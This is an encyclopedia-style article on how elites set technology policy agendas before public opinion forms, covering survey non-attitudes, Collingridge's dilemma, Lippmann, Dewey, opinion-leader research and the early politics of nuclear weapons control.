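# Elite agenda-setting on new technologies before public opinion forms

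## What it means to set an agenda before the public has a view

Elite agenda-setting is the process by which a few influential people decide which problems a government, industry or profession takes up and which remedies it considers. With a new technology, this often happens early. Scientists, officials, funders and executives may argue for years about the risks of a technique that most citizens have never heard of. By the time a polling firm asks about it, a committee has met, a code of practice exists and the main options have names. Researchers have traced this pattern in nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, the ozone layer and, most recently, artificial intelligence. They disagree about how far these elites actually lead, partly because "elites lead" can mean several things.

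### Elites, agendas and norms

In this field, an elite is the group of people whose office, expertise, money or platform gives them far more influence over an issue than an ordinary citizen has. The term implies nothing about merit, and who belongs depends on the issue. A molecular biologist may belong to the elite on gene splicing but not on pensions.

Members of an elite have different means of influence. Scientists usually give the first account of what could go wrong, and their influence lasts only as long as others believe them. Officials control committees, drafting and timetables, although they do not typically dominate the process from beginning to end, according to an open textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges. Company leaders can change a product without waiting for a law. Funders affect which research gets done and which advocacy groups exist. Party leaders tend to get involved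 later, and they matter because many voters look to them when deciding which side to take. Journalists influence how many people hear about any of this.

Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, separates "visible" promoters of a policy, such as lobbyists and advocates, from "hidden" ones, such as academics and analysts. These roles overlap. Signé cites an argument by Khanal and colleagues (2025) that the largest technology companies now fill every role at once by drawing attention to some problems over others, presenting their own platforms as the solution, and paying for lobbying and research. Elites also disagree among themselves, and much of the history of technology policy consists of disputes between groups of experts.

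An agenda is the short list of problems and options that decision-makers are seriously considering at a given time. This definition is based on the work of the political scientist John Kingdon, whom Maricopa Community Colleges' *Agendas and Agenda Setting* quotes. The options matter as much as the problems. For example, a parliament debating how to license a technology has already taken up the problem, and may already have dropped the option of a ban. Agenda-setting means influencing what gets onto the list. Choosing among the items is a separate step, and Signé stresses that many ideas reach the list but never become policy.

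Early agenda-setting often produces a norm well before it produces a law. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) report in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* that scholars broadly agree a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states or doctors. Norms differ from other rules in their "oughtness". People who break a norm meet disapproval and tend to explain themselves. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which explained why it felt compelled to keep using land mines in South Korea. It would have had no need to do so without an emerging norm against mines. So a norm can exist while the conduct it condemns continues. A norm can also be bad even though its promoters always think it good, as when slaveholders thought slavery proper.

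Public opinion is the hardest of these terms to define. Howe and Krosnick, in *The Psychology of Public Opinion*, define it as opinions on matters of public debate that have significant implications for society. They also list rival meanings: the sum of individual views as polls record them, the majority view, a general consensus, or a fiction that politicians and the press project for their own ends. A poll adds up people's answers, but those answers may not be opinions.

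### Three claims inside "elites lead"

The claim that elites lead on new technologies can mean that elites choose which questions get decided, that they shape what the public comes to think, or that their early choices last after the public forms a view. Each of these can be true without the others. Suppose that scientists persuade a ministry to license a new crop, but voters turn against it for their own reasons and parliament bans it. Elites chose the question, but they didn't shape public opinion and their decision didn't last. Or suppose that an explosion puts a subject on the agenda against the wishes of every insider, and voters then adopt their party's position. In that case, elites shaped opinion on a question they had tried to avoid.

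The claim that elites choose the questions is weaker if public attention regularly rises before officials' attention, and weaker still if issues reach the agenda despite insiders' efforts to keep them off it. The evidence is mixed. Signé contrasts Barberá and colleagues (2019), who found that the public played no strong part in shaping agendas across policy areas, with Schiff (2024), who found that public attention to AI on social media did lead policymakers' attention. Timing alone does not establish influence, though, because the same event can alert both groups and reach one of them sooner.

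Strong evidence against the claim that elites shape what people think would be opinion that moves before leaders take positions, or that holds firm when united leaders push the other way. The political scientist John Zaller built the best-known model of top-down opinion in a 1992 book. He later still thought the core of the model was sound, but conceded that the book understated the force of opinions that elites cannot easily shape and that citizens may be unable to put into words for an interviewer. Surveys can therefore miss exactly the views that would refute the claim of elite influence.

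The claim that early choices last is wrong if rules are quickly and easily overturned once voters take an interest. A fair test therefore needs a case where the public has taken an interest and wants something different. A code of practice that survives for thirty years because nobody outside the profession has read it is little evidence either way. The test should also look at what people do as well as what they say, because they may keep professing a norm after they have stopped following it.

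### How to tell whether opinion has formed

Some people will give pollsters an opinion on an issue that does not exist. George Bishop, a political scientist, once asked respondents whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which he had made up, should remain law. A third took a firm position, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), a short notice of a magazine story. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public also gave opinions on fictitious policies, and that people who called themselves interested in politics did so more often. Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no real opinion on the question. No single test reliably identifies non-attitudes, so researchers use several.

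The simplest way to tell whether the public has a view is to count the people who answer "don't know". The count depends heavily on whether the interviewer offers that answer. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reports an experiment on the 1978 General Social Survey, a long-running US poll, in which people were asked where they stood on a scale from liberal to conservative. When the interviewer left out the "don't know" option, 4.7% said they did not know, compared with 22.4% when the interviewer included it. Embarrassment also affects the count. Howe and Krosnick describe a study in which more people admitted to having no opinion of an environmental clean-up plan when they could write their answer down and drop it in a sealed box than when they had to say it aloud. A low "don't know" figure from a question that offers only "support" and "oppose" is therefore almost worthless as a sign that the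 public has made up its mind.

Asking the same people again is a more demanding test of whether they hold an opinion. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, made this test famous by arguing that much of the change between interviews came from people who had no opinion to begin with. Critics whom Smith reviews instead blame vague questions, which can make a steady view look erratic. An interview may also start people thinking about the subject, and experiments show that respondents are less likely to report having no opinion the second time. Unstable answers are therefore a warning that people may have no opinion, and they become persuasive evidence when several differently worded questions on the subject all produce them.

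Another way to check whether people have formed an opinion is to change a question's wording or remind them of costs, since a formed opinion should survive both. In *Yankelovich Offers Perspectives On 14 Years Of Practice* (2004), the pollster Daniel Yankelovich recalls looking at about 17 polls on President Clinton's health care plan, which showed average support of 71%. Support fell to 34% when interviewers pressed people on costs and inconvenience. Questions that dwell on drawbacks push people in one direction, so the fall probably reflects persuasion as well as weakly held opinions. Pollsters can also make opinion look more settled than it is by supplying the arguments themselves. In November 2010, ABC News and the *Washington Post* read respondents a short case for and against full-body scanners at airports, then found 64% in favour, 32% against and only 4% unsure. Moore (2011), in *Contemporary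 Issues with Public Policy Polls*, calls such results hypothetical because at best they show what people might think if everyone heard the arguments in that form.

Another test is whether an answer fits a person's other views. Yankelovich treats gross contradictions as a mark of what he calls raw opinion, though he also warns against mistaking a tidy ideology for good judgement. This may be the weakest test for new technologies, because nobody yet knows which views belong together. For example, a voter can distrust both regulators and the companies they would regulate without being confused.

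Salience, or how much an issue counts when people judge a candidate or vote, matters most to politicians. Moore measured something close to it in a poll on New York's bicycle lanes by asking people how upset they would be if the city did the opposite of what they had just said they wanted. After he set aside those who would not be upset, supporters and opponents were about equal in number, and a majority of people were unengaged. Two other polls at about the same time that used a plain either-or question had shown overwhelming support, with only 6% or 7% having no view. People who consider an issue important don't necessarily know more about it. In a Gallup survey that Smith cites, 65% of those who thought a balanced federal budget very important knew that the budget was in deficit, compared with 85% of those who thought it unimportant.

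Yankelovich combined several of these checks in a "mushiness index", which his firm developed in the early 1980s with money from *Time* magazine, according to MediaPost. Faunalytics' *Overcoming The Illusion Of Public Opinion* lists the index's four questions: how much the issue affects people personally, whether they feel well enough informed, how often they discuss it with family and friends, and how firm they think their position is.

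An invented example combines the tests. A firm asks 1,000 people whether the government should license laboratories that make a new kind of synthetic enzyme, and allows only "yes" or "no". Seven hundred say yes, and a newspaper reports that 70% of the public back licensing. A month later the firm asks the same people the same question, and half of each group change their answer, 350 from yes to no and 150 from no to yes. Support falls to 50%, although nothing has happened in the meantime. Only 350 people said yes both times, and even they may have no view, because about half of the original supporters would have said yes again if everyone had answered the second time by tossing a coin.

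A stable total is not evidence that individual opinions are stable. If 250 people had switched in each direction, half the sample would again have changed sides, but both polls would have shown 70% and the newspaper could have reported steady public backing.

Finally, the firm asks how important the issue is, and 20 of the 1,000 respondents call it important. A legislator who votes against licensing goes against 700 respondents in the first poll but risks perhaps 20 votes, and some of those 20 people may dislike the rule anyway. The 70% is better read as willingness to accept licensing than as a demand for it, and most of these people would probably accept having no licensing too.

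### Collingridge's dilemma

When the public has no view yet, whoever drafts the rule has a lot of freedom, and that freedom matters most while the technology is young. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must know about them and be able to change the technology, but they can seldom do both at once. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

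Collingridge's example, retold in Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), is the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter the design and use of cars, but no one could have foreseen air pollution, lead in petrol or what driving would do to social life. Today everyone can see these effects, but little can be done about them quickly. *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates the dilemma, saying that effects become evident only once people have built the technology into products, scaled it up and made it part of economic life. Change also becomes expensive as the technology spreads, because other technologies develop around it and altering one means altering many.

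Collingridge was writing about knowledge and the cost of change, not about polls. But the period when a technology is cheap to change is probably also a period of non-attitudes, since most people form a view of a technology by living with it or hearing a quarrel over it. If so, those who act early have no settled public opinion to answer to, while waiting for one makes every correction more expensive. This could explain early leadership by a few without any conspiracy. The growing cost of change is also a reason to expect early choices to last, whether or not voters come to like them.

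His own advice was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo at little expense. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that someone must decide how much of it to buy in the early days, when nobody can estimate the price. In 1908 no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes, because no one foresaw that they would be a problem. Croy also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because prediction improves by degrees. An engineer in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. Croy's more modest proposal, that developers should keep at least some easily corrected options among those they pursue, seems sounder.

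Even well-timed control can go wrong by addressing the wrong question. Genus and Stirling see this danger in "responsible innovation", a movement that tries to bring ethics and public discussion into research early, because its practitioners can end up focusing more on how to follow an existing path than on which path to choose. They also recall what Collingridge's readers know as the Kehoe problem. In the 1930s, the findings of one leading authority on environmental lead came to determine the threshold for safe exposure, and the threshold was wrong. One might add that a debate about where to set the threshold is already narrow, because it leaves out whether the lead needs to be there at all.

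Collingridge had little faith that experts would notice. He thought their work was too optimistic, too technical and too close to the needs of the large organisations that commission it. He also thought competition between firms or nations made matters worse, because rivals race to perfect one design and stop looking at others. He proposed keeping the argument open for as long as possible and sharing power among the affected groups, each with a veto. Genus and Stirling point out that he did not say how to decide in advance who counts as affected, or how those people would gain real influence over the decision.

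## Early theories of who forms public opinion, 1922–1964

Collingridge wanted the groups that a technology affects to share power over it. Almost sixty years earlier, the American journalist Walter Lippmann had argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that most citizens could not use such power, because they see so little of what they are supposed to govern. The philosopher John Dewey wrote a famous reply. From the 1940s onwards, survey researchers collected evidence relevant to both men's arguments.

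### Lippmann's insiders and outsiders

Lippmann began with an island where English, French and German residents got mail by steamer once every sixty days. In mid-September 1914 they learned that their countries had been at war for more than six weeks, during which they had kept treating one another as friends. He thought everyone lives like this to some degree. People act on a simplified picture of the world, which he called a "pseudo-environment", but their actions have consequences in the real one.

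Leaders have pictures in their heads too. In September 1919, US senators read in the *Washington Post* that American marines had landed on the Dalmatian coast under British orders. They called for an inquiry into whether this was true, but were soon arguing as if it were. In fact, the Italian government had asked for the landing. But leaders also have, in Lippmann's view, direct contact with some part of events and a good deal of control over what others learn about them. In February 1916, the French high command did not know how the Germans had captured Fort Douaumont, near Verdun, so it published an account of a bitter battle there. In fact, a few German soldiers had crawled in through an open door without a battle.

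Lippmann next argued that large numbers of people acting together can strike, boycott, applaud or vote, but cannot draft a law or negotiate a treaty. Even in a referendum, a voter who thinks of an amendment can only vote yes or no on the bill as written. "The Many can elect after the Few have nominated," he wrote. This part of his argument matters most for agenda-setting, and it doesn't depend on voters being ignorant. A nation of physicists voting on nuclear power would still need someone to write the question. But the people who write it are limited in what they can propose, because they have to guess what voters will refuse.

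In 1922 Lippmann hoped that independent bodies of experts would make unseen facts intelligible to decision-makers. In *The Phantom Public* (Lippmann, 1925), he expected less of everyone. He cited an inquiry into Chicago's 1923 mayoral election, in which 723,000 of 1.4 million eligible voters took part. About a quarter of the non-voters interviewed said they were wholly uninterested. He now divided people into insiders, whose position rather than talent lets them understand a problem and act on it, and outsiders, who lack that position. Everybody is an outsider on most questions. He also denied that "the public" is a fixed body. When railwaymen strike, the public may be the farmers who depend on the trains, and in a dispute over farm tariffs it may include the railwaymen.

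Lippmann thought that outsiders seldom notice a problem until the crisis is obvious, and that they lose interest once it has passed. In his view, they cannot judge the merits of a dispute, but they can judge whether one side is following a settled rule while the other is simply asserting its will, and then support the side that seems more reasonable.

In his 1922 book, Lippmann wanted experts to supply facts to those who decide. By his 1925 book, he regarded even public officials as outsiders to most of the problems they handled, and he preferred that the parties directly involved settle them. Neither book fits his common reputation as a champion of rule by experts very well. Applied to a new technology, his preference would give the scientists and firms developing it the first say, and it would work badly for people who do not yet know that the technology affects them. He also admitted that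 the public does not challenge power that provokes no crisis until someone else challenges it. His scheme has no check on insiders who agree with one another or keep their disagreements private.

Much of his evidence comes from wartime, when governments control information more tightly than they usually can. The Chicago figures show that many people took no interest in a city election, but not that they would have had nothing useful to say about a matter that affected them.

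### Dewey's reply

John Dewey, in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), accepted much of this diagnosis. He agreed that citizens were confused, that organised interests could manipulate them, and that the actions of one group now affected distant people who could not have foreseen the consequences. But he thought that experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are meant to serve and are left with private knowledge, "which in social matters is not knowledge at all". The person who wears a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, he wrote, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it.

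Dewey saw public discussion as partly a way to uncover troubles and help people discover which interests they share. Voting matters, in his view, because someone who wants a majority must first consult, argue and persuade. He conceded that majority rule by itself is as foolish as its critics claim, but he was interested in how a majority forms, including how people change a proposal to meet objections.

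He also thought the case for government by experts undermined itself. If the masses are as ignorant, jealous and unstable as its supporters say, they are unlikely to submit quietly to a panel of intellectuals. The experts would need allies, so they would have to serve big business or join with the masses, who would then have a share in government again. He also thought expertise was most useful in technical matters, after someone had decided the purpose of a policy.

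Dewey partly agreed with Lippmann. He also wanted experts to investigate and publish the facts, and he did not expect most people to be able to do this work themselves. He thought the public needed only to judge how the findings affected common concerns, and that nobody could know how well it would judge until open inquiry had replaced secrecy and propaganda. He pointed out that an ordinary mechanic of his day could discuss ohms and amperes, which Newton could not. The two men's main disagreement was over whether experts should report to decision-makers, as Lippmann proposed in 1922, or to everyone, as Dewey wanted.

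Dewey's argument is weakest on practical matters. He called the improvement of debate "*the* problem of the public" and placed his hopes in local, face-to-face communities, but declined to examine how anyone would rebuild them. His comparison with a shoe also works poorly for a technology at its earliest stage, because nobody has used it yet. His argument gets stronger as people gain experience of a technology, but by Collingridge's reasoning, that is also when changing it becomes expensive.

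### Opinion leaders next door

Neither writer had systematic evidence of how people make up their minds. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet collected some during the 1940 presidential campaign and published it in *The People's Choice* (1944). Their interviewers questioned a panel of 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, every month from May to November. They also interviewed comparison groups less often, to check whether repeated questioning was changing people's answers.

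The campaign moved only about 8% of people from one party to the other, and strengthened a choice that many more had already made. When the researchers asked what had influenced them, people often mentioned conversations. The team therefore asked whether respondents had recently tried to persuade anyone about politics, or had been asked for political advice, and classed about a fifth of them as "opinion leaders". Katz (2022) recalls in *His Master's Voice* the suspicion that these leaders followed political news more closely than the people they influenced. This led to the hypothesis of a "two-step flow", in which ideas pass from radio and print to opinion leaders, and from them to less active people.

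The Erie County data could not properly test it. The panel consisted of scattered individuals, so the researchers had people who claimed to give advice but no record of who had taken it. For the next study, in Decatur, Illinois, interviewers asked women about recent changes in their purchases, clothing, film choices and opinions on public affairs. They asked who had influenced each change, then tried to find the people named. Katz and Lazarsfeld reported the results, based on 718 women over the age of 16, in *Personal Influence* (1955).

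They compared leaders with other women by stage of life, social status and how much they mixed with others. The leaders differed by subject. Young single women tended to lead on fashion and films, and older women with large families on household shopping. Status made more difference in public affairs, but even there an opinion leader was typically a relative, friend or neighbour.

These opinion leaders were not elites in the agenda-setting sense. A woman in Decatur whose sister asked her about the peace settlement could influence her sister, but not the terms of the settlement or which parts of it the newspapers covered. The two-step flow describes what happens after news has reached a town, so a small group of officials and editors could have decided what the news would be and still persuaded no one. In 1978 the sociologist Todd Gitlin made the related criticism that studies of short-term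 changes of mind overlooked the media's power to define what is normal and what is in dispute.

Other critics questioned the steps themselves. News of a major event usually reaches most people directly, so the hypothesis describes the spread of advice better than the spread of information. Opinion leaders consult other opinion leaders, which adds more steps, and people who give advice on politics often ask for it too. Some people hear little political talk. In a 1957 review, *The Two-Step Flow of Communication*, Katz judged that later studies had largely supported the original idea while refining it considerably. The finding that other people stand between the media and the individual has probably lasted better than the tidy division into leaders and followers.

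### Almond's attentive public

The political scientist Gabriel Almond added a layer of the public that both Lippmann and the two-step studies lacked. In *The American People and Foreign Policy* (1950), he argued that most Americans responded to foreign affairs with a mood, such as alarm or indifference, rather than a considered view. He distinguished them from an "attentive public", which followed the subject closely enough to form an audience for the elites who competed over policy. Its members held no office and did not draft policy, but they could recognise a bad argument, and an official who lost their support might struggle to persuade anyone else.

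Almond's idea of an attentive public fits specialised subjects better than Lippmann's division into insiders and outsiders. On a technical question, the attentive public might include schoolteachers, engineers in other fields and readers of science magazines. Because these people choose to pay attention, their agreement with a policy is not good evidence of what others would think of it. Almond's claim that public moods on foreign policy were unstable had weaker support. When William Caspary re-examined the polls in 1970, he found that support for an active American role abroad had been fairly steady.

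### Converse's coin-tossers and Achen's reply

Converse's study did the most to spread doubts about mass opinion. It used interviews that the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center conducted in the autumn of 1956 with 1,929 adults, chosen by probability sampling from private households across the United States. The center interviewed members of this panel again in 1958 and 1960. Converse found that on a typical policy question, only about 65 percent of people took the same side in two successive interviews, when 50 percent would have done so by chance.

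Converse needed the third round of interviews to distinguish people who had really changed their minds from people who answered at random. If opinions drift over time, the 1956 answers should predict those of 1958 better than those of 1960. On whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, they predicted both about equally well. Converse inferred that a small group of respondents had fixed opinions and a much larger group answered as if at random. Zaller and Feldman (1992) quote his conclusion that large parts of an electorate "simply do not have meaningful beliefs", even on issues that elites have fought over for years.

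He also argued that organised opinions start with small groups of politically active people, who work out which positions belong together, for instance that someone who wants lower taxes should also want less regulation. As these sets of positions spread, they lose much of their logic. In the 1956 interviews, only about one person in forty judged parties and candidates mainly by an abstract standard such as left and right.

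Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, replied that nearly all of the inconsistency in people's survey answers came from vague questions rather than from any failing in the respondents. He built a model of how people answer surveys that allowed for this vagueness, and applied it to the main earlier study.

The dispute is hard to settle because both explanations can produce the same correlations between interviews, whether the interviews are two years apart or four. Suppose the correlation between answers in any two interviews is 0.4, where 1 means that people keep their positions exactly and 0 means that one answer is no guide to the other. This would happen if 40% of people had fixed opinions and 60% chose their answers by coin toss. It would also happen if everybody had a fixed opinion, but only 40% of the variation in answers reflected differences of opinion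 and the rest was noise from bad wording.

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder argued in 2008 that averaging several questions on a subject cancels out the noise and reveals stable opinions in much of the public. In the invented case, averaging ten questions would raise the correlation from 0.4 to about 0.87. But the correlation would rise this much on either account, provided that the people with fixed opinions lean the same way on all ten questions and the others toss a new coin each time. To tell the two accounts apart, a researcher would also have to look at each person's average. If Converse were right, about 60% of people would have averages near the middle, because their coin tosses would roughly cancel out.

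Achen's reply matters because democratic theory has little to start from if citizens have no views for a government to respond to. But "error" in a model like Achen's can come from a bad question or from a respondent who has no opinion, and a person can lean steadily one way on welfare or race without having a view on a particular bill. Zaller later took a position between Converse's and Achen's and built it into his model of how people adopt opinions from leaders.

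### A technology that few people have heard of

Lippmann listed the conditions in which a leader has a free hand: the people whose support he needs are far from the action, the results are hidden or delayed, the obligations are indirect or not yet due, and agreeing is pleasant. He was thinking of foreign policy, which he contrasted with local affairs, where people can see what they are paying for. A technology still in the laboratory meets most of these conditions. On his account, insiders will write the rules with little interference until something goes visibly wrong. Only then will the public get involved, look for a hero and a villain, and focus more on how the insiders have behaved than on the technical merits.

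If the two-step account is right, neighbours will make little difference before a technology is widely known, because people who have heard nothing about it have nothing to pass on. The only outside audience would be Almond's small attentive public. A polling firm that asked everyone else would get the random answers that Converse described. Achen's defence of the voter is weakest here. He explains how a vague question can hide a real opinion, but no wording can reveal an opinion of a technique that the respondent has never come across. People may still have firm views on related matters, such as whether they trust the companies involved or whether some kinds of research are wrong in themselves. They could apply those views to a new technology very quickly once it had a name.

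The theories differ most over what happens then. Converse's account implies that people will learn from political leaders which side to take, and so will repeat arguments that insiders have already made. Dewey's implies that the people affected will raise problems that no expert had put on the agenda.

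## Atomic scientists and the control of nuclear weapons, 1945–1972

The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, got almost nothing they asked for until the public learned of the bomb on 6 August 1945. Hardly anyone outside the project could have had an opinion about the bomb before then, which suggests that experts do not always have a free hand when the public has no view.

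### Arguments in secret

In *The Politics of Failure*, a study of more than 500 opinion surveys, Graham (1989) counts five failed attempts before Hiroshima to interest the American government in controlling atomic weapons. In February 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked Frédéric Joliot, in France, to withhold his results on nuclear fission. Joliot refused, and by the end of the year scientists had published almost 100 papers on the subject. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr later argued in person to Roosevelt and Churchill for international control, but both rejected it. Szilard then tried to reach President Truman through political contacts in Kansas City, and Truman sent him to James Byrnes, the future Secretary of State. After they met, Szilard thought policy-makers were ignorant and Byrnes thought scientists were naive.

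*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written by a committee at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, argued that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for only a few years because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics. It warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race and make international control harder to negotiate, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), the Interim Committee that advised Truman on atomic policy had already recommended on 1 June using the bomb on Japan without warning. The Chicago committee finished its report on 11 June. A few days later, four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, told the Interim Committee that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

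In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated 17 July, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. Sixty-nine colleagues signed with him. Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

Because the public did not know about the weapon, officials could act freely. The dissenting scientists understood it better than anyone, but they were outsiders to the decision, and secrecy stopped them from looking for allies.

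### The fight over the May–Johnson bill

Hiroshima ended the secrecy about the bomb's existence, and the scientists' next campaign was a public one against the May–Johnson bill. The bill, drafted by the War Department, would have given a new commission sweeping powers over atomic research and left room for military control. On 3 October 1945, Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, testified for the bill alongside its two leading scientific administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence also found it acceptable, with some misgivings. Most of the opposition came from less senior scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, so the scientists' movement was partly a revolt against the profession's own leaders.

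The rebel scientists lobbied in Washington and wrote for the press. They wanted civilian control, less secrecy in research and international control of the weapons. The American Physical Society says they summed up these aims as "No secret; no defense; world control!" The Chicago group recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, to criticise the bill. According to a report in TIME's *The Atomic Age*, scientists' protests flooded the House committee, which was already overhauling the text. Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a substitute on 20 December 1945. Truman signed the substitute on 1 August 1946 as the Atomic Energy Act, which put five civilians in charge of atomic energy.

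The scientists won civilian control, but the law that established it worked against their other two aims. The exposure of a Soviet spy ring in Canada in February 1946 strengthened the case for secrecy, and the final Act allowed the death penalty for some disclosures. It also prohibited exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed.

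### What the public already believed

The scientists' views on using the bomb were far from those of most Americans. In Gallup's first poll on its use, in August 1945, 85% approved of dropping it on Japanese cities. When the National Opinion Research Center asked people in September what they would have done, 67% said they would have bombed the cities and 27% said they would have chosen a place where nobody lived. In an informal poll at the Chicago laboratory, which Graham also reports, only 15% of scientists supported using the bomb in whatever way would force a surrender. The rest wanted a demonstration, though 46% of all those polled wanted it carried out against a military target in Japan.

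The public approved of the bombing but gave little priority to controlling the bomb afterward. When Gallup asked in October 1945 about the most important problem of the coming year, 42% said jobs and 2% said controlling the atomic bomb.

The fullest evidence comes from surveys in June and August 1946, before and after the US Navy's atomic tests at Bikini, an atoll in the Pacific. Eberhart (1947) published a short report on the results, followed by a book, *American opinion on world affairs in the atomic age* (Cottrell and Eberhart, 1948). Ninety-eight percent of people had heard of the bomb. Half said they were not at all worried, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Most of the unworried accepted that the bomb was dangerous but thought it was a matter for the government, or were too busy to think about it.

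These surveys also give a rough indication of whether the public accepted the scientists' slogan. Many people accepted that there was no lasting secret, since they expected other countries to have the bomb fairly soon. Yet most of those who opposed giving the secret to the United Nations had just told the interviewer that they expected this too. Only a quarter agreed that there was no defence against the bomb, while well over a third thought the United States would develop one in time. Their usual reason was that scientists clever enough to invent the bomb could invent a defence, so respect for the physicists made people less likely to believe their warning.

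Opinion on "world control" depended on how interviewers described it. Graham finds that over 70% of respondents at first favoured negotiations on international control, and that 77% thought an international body should be able to punish people who tried to make nuclear weapons. But in Eberhart's surveys, among respondents who knew what the United Nations was, an overwhelming majority opposed giving it control of the bomb, mostly because they took this to mean handing the secret of the bomb to foreigners. A third of the public could not say what the United Nations was for. Opposition to sharing the secret held at 60% or more under several wordings from August 1945 to October 1946, so by survey researchers' tests it was a formed opinion, while opinion on how international control should work was much closer to a non-attitude.

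Little evidence suggests that the scientists changed many minds. When interviewers mentioned that scientists expected the bomb to spread, the share of respondents who agreed rose by only five percentage points. Between autumn 1945 and November 1946, when the scientists' publicity was at its peak, opposition to building more bombs fell from 48% to about a quarter. The size of this fall is uncertain because the questions varied, but opinion was moving away from the scientists.

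### From Acheson–Lilienthal to Baruch

On 3 October 1945, in the same message that backed the May–Johnson bill, Truman committed himself to talks on international control, which most of his cabinet opposed. Graham argues that public opinion and pressure from the British Prime Minister, Clement Attlee, forced him to do so. But the surveys Graham cites as evidence of strong public support for negotiations date from December onwards, as does a confidential poll that Byrnes ordered and received within 24 hours. These polls came too late to explain Truman's initial commitment, though they may help to explain why the administration persisted.

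Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to design a plan. Its board of consultants, led by David Lilienthal with Oppenheimer as the main scientific influence, thought that inspection alone would fail. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the plan, inspectors who only watched other people's work would not know enough to recognise a new danger. The consultants therefore wanted an international agency to own and run the dangerous activities, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, left safer research to individual countries. International ownership would have made cheating easier to spot, since any nation caught running its own uranium plant would have had no innocent explanation. Most voters saw the plan as sharing the secret of the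 bomb. The consultants admitted in the report that it would end the American monopoly sooner, but they thought the monopoly was bound to end anyway.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a conservative financier, to present the plan. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). By then he had limited the plan's provisions for international ownership, particularly of mines, after lobbying by mine owners. He had also added swift punishment for violators, removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters and required safeguards to be working before anything else took effect.

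The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite sequence, in which countries would ban and destroy atomic weapons first and set up controls later. The United States would then have given up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building, whereas Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs. Neither side was willing to go first. The commission voted for Baruch's plan on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out.

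Baruch may have expected the talks to fail. According to Lilienthal's diary, Oppenheimer reported that Baruch and his staff had no hope of agreement and talked of "preparing the American people" for a Russian refusal. Graham shows that Baruch followed the polls closely and told an adviser to keep the talks going until the public came to share his delegation's view. The share of the public who believed the Soviet Union would cooperate fell from the high 40s during the war to the low 20s, in percent, by 1947.

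At home, the scientists had to persuade enough members of Congress to prefer one bill to another. They had a sponsor in the Senate and a long American tradition of civilian authority over the army, and their proposal did not require voters to give up anything they valued. International control, by contrast, required the consent of Soviet leaders, who were already building their own bomb, and disclosures that most Americans rejected. Graham blames the advocates of international control for ignoring public opinion. Ignoring it did make it easier for Baruch to rewrite their plan, but paying more attention to American polls would probably not have won Stalin's consent. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support, though in this case some supporters expected the scheme to fail.

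### Pugwash, fallout and the test ban

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and both it and the United States went on to build hydrogen bombs. In March 1954 an American test in the Pacific, code-named Bravo, showered radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew later died. Because of fallout, a secret weapons programme might now affect anyone's health.

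Scientists responded publicly and privately. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death, along with nine others, mostly scientists. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and asked readers to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". Two years later, 22 scientists and scholars from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Participants in the Pugwash conferences that followed kept their discussions private so that they could speak without committing their governments.

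In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Graham, using 42 national and 18 state polls, disputes the usual explanation that mass alarm over fallout forced governments to act. A month after Bravo, 71% of Americans wanted hydrogen bomb tests to go ahead. From 1946 to 1963, support for continued testing averaged 60%. In surveys from 1958 onwards, only about 10% to 20% of people gave fallout as their reason for opposing tests or supporting a ban.

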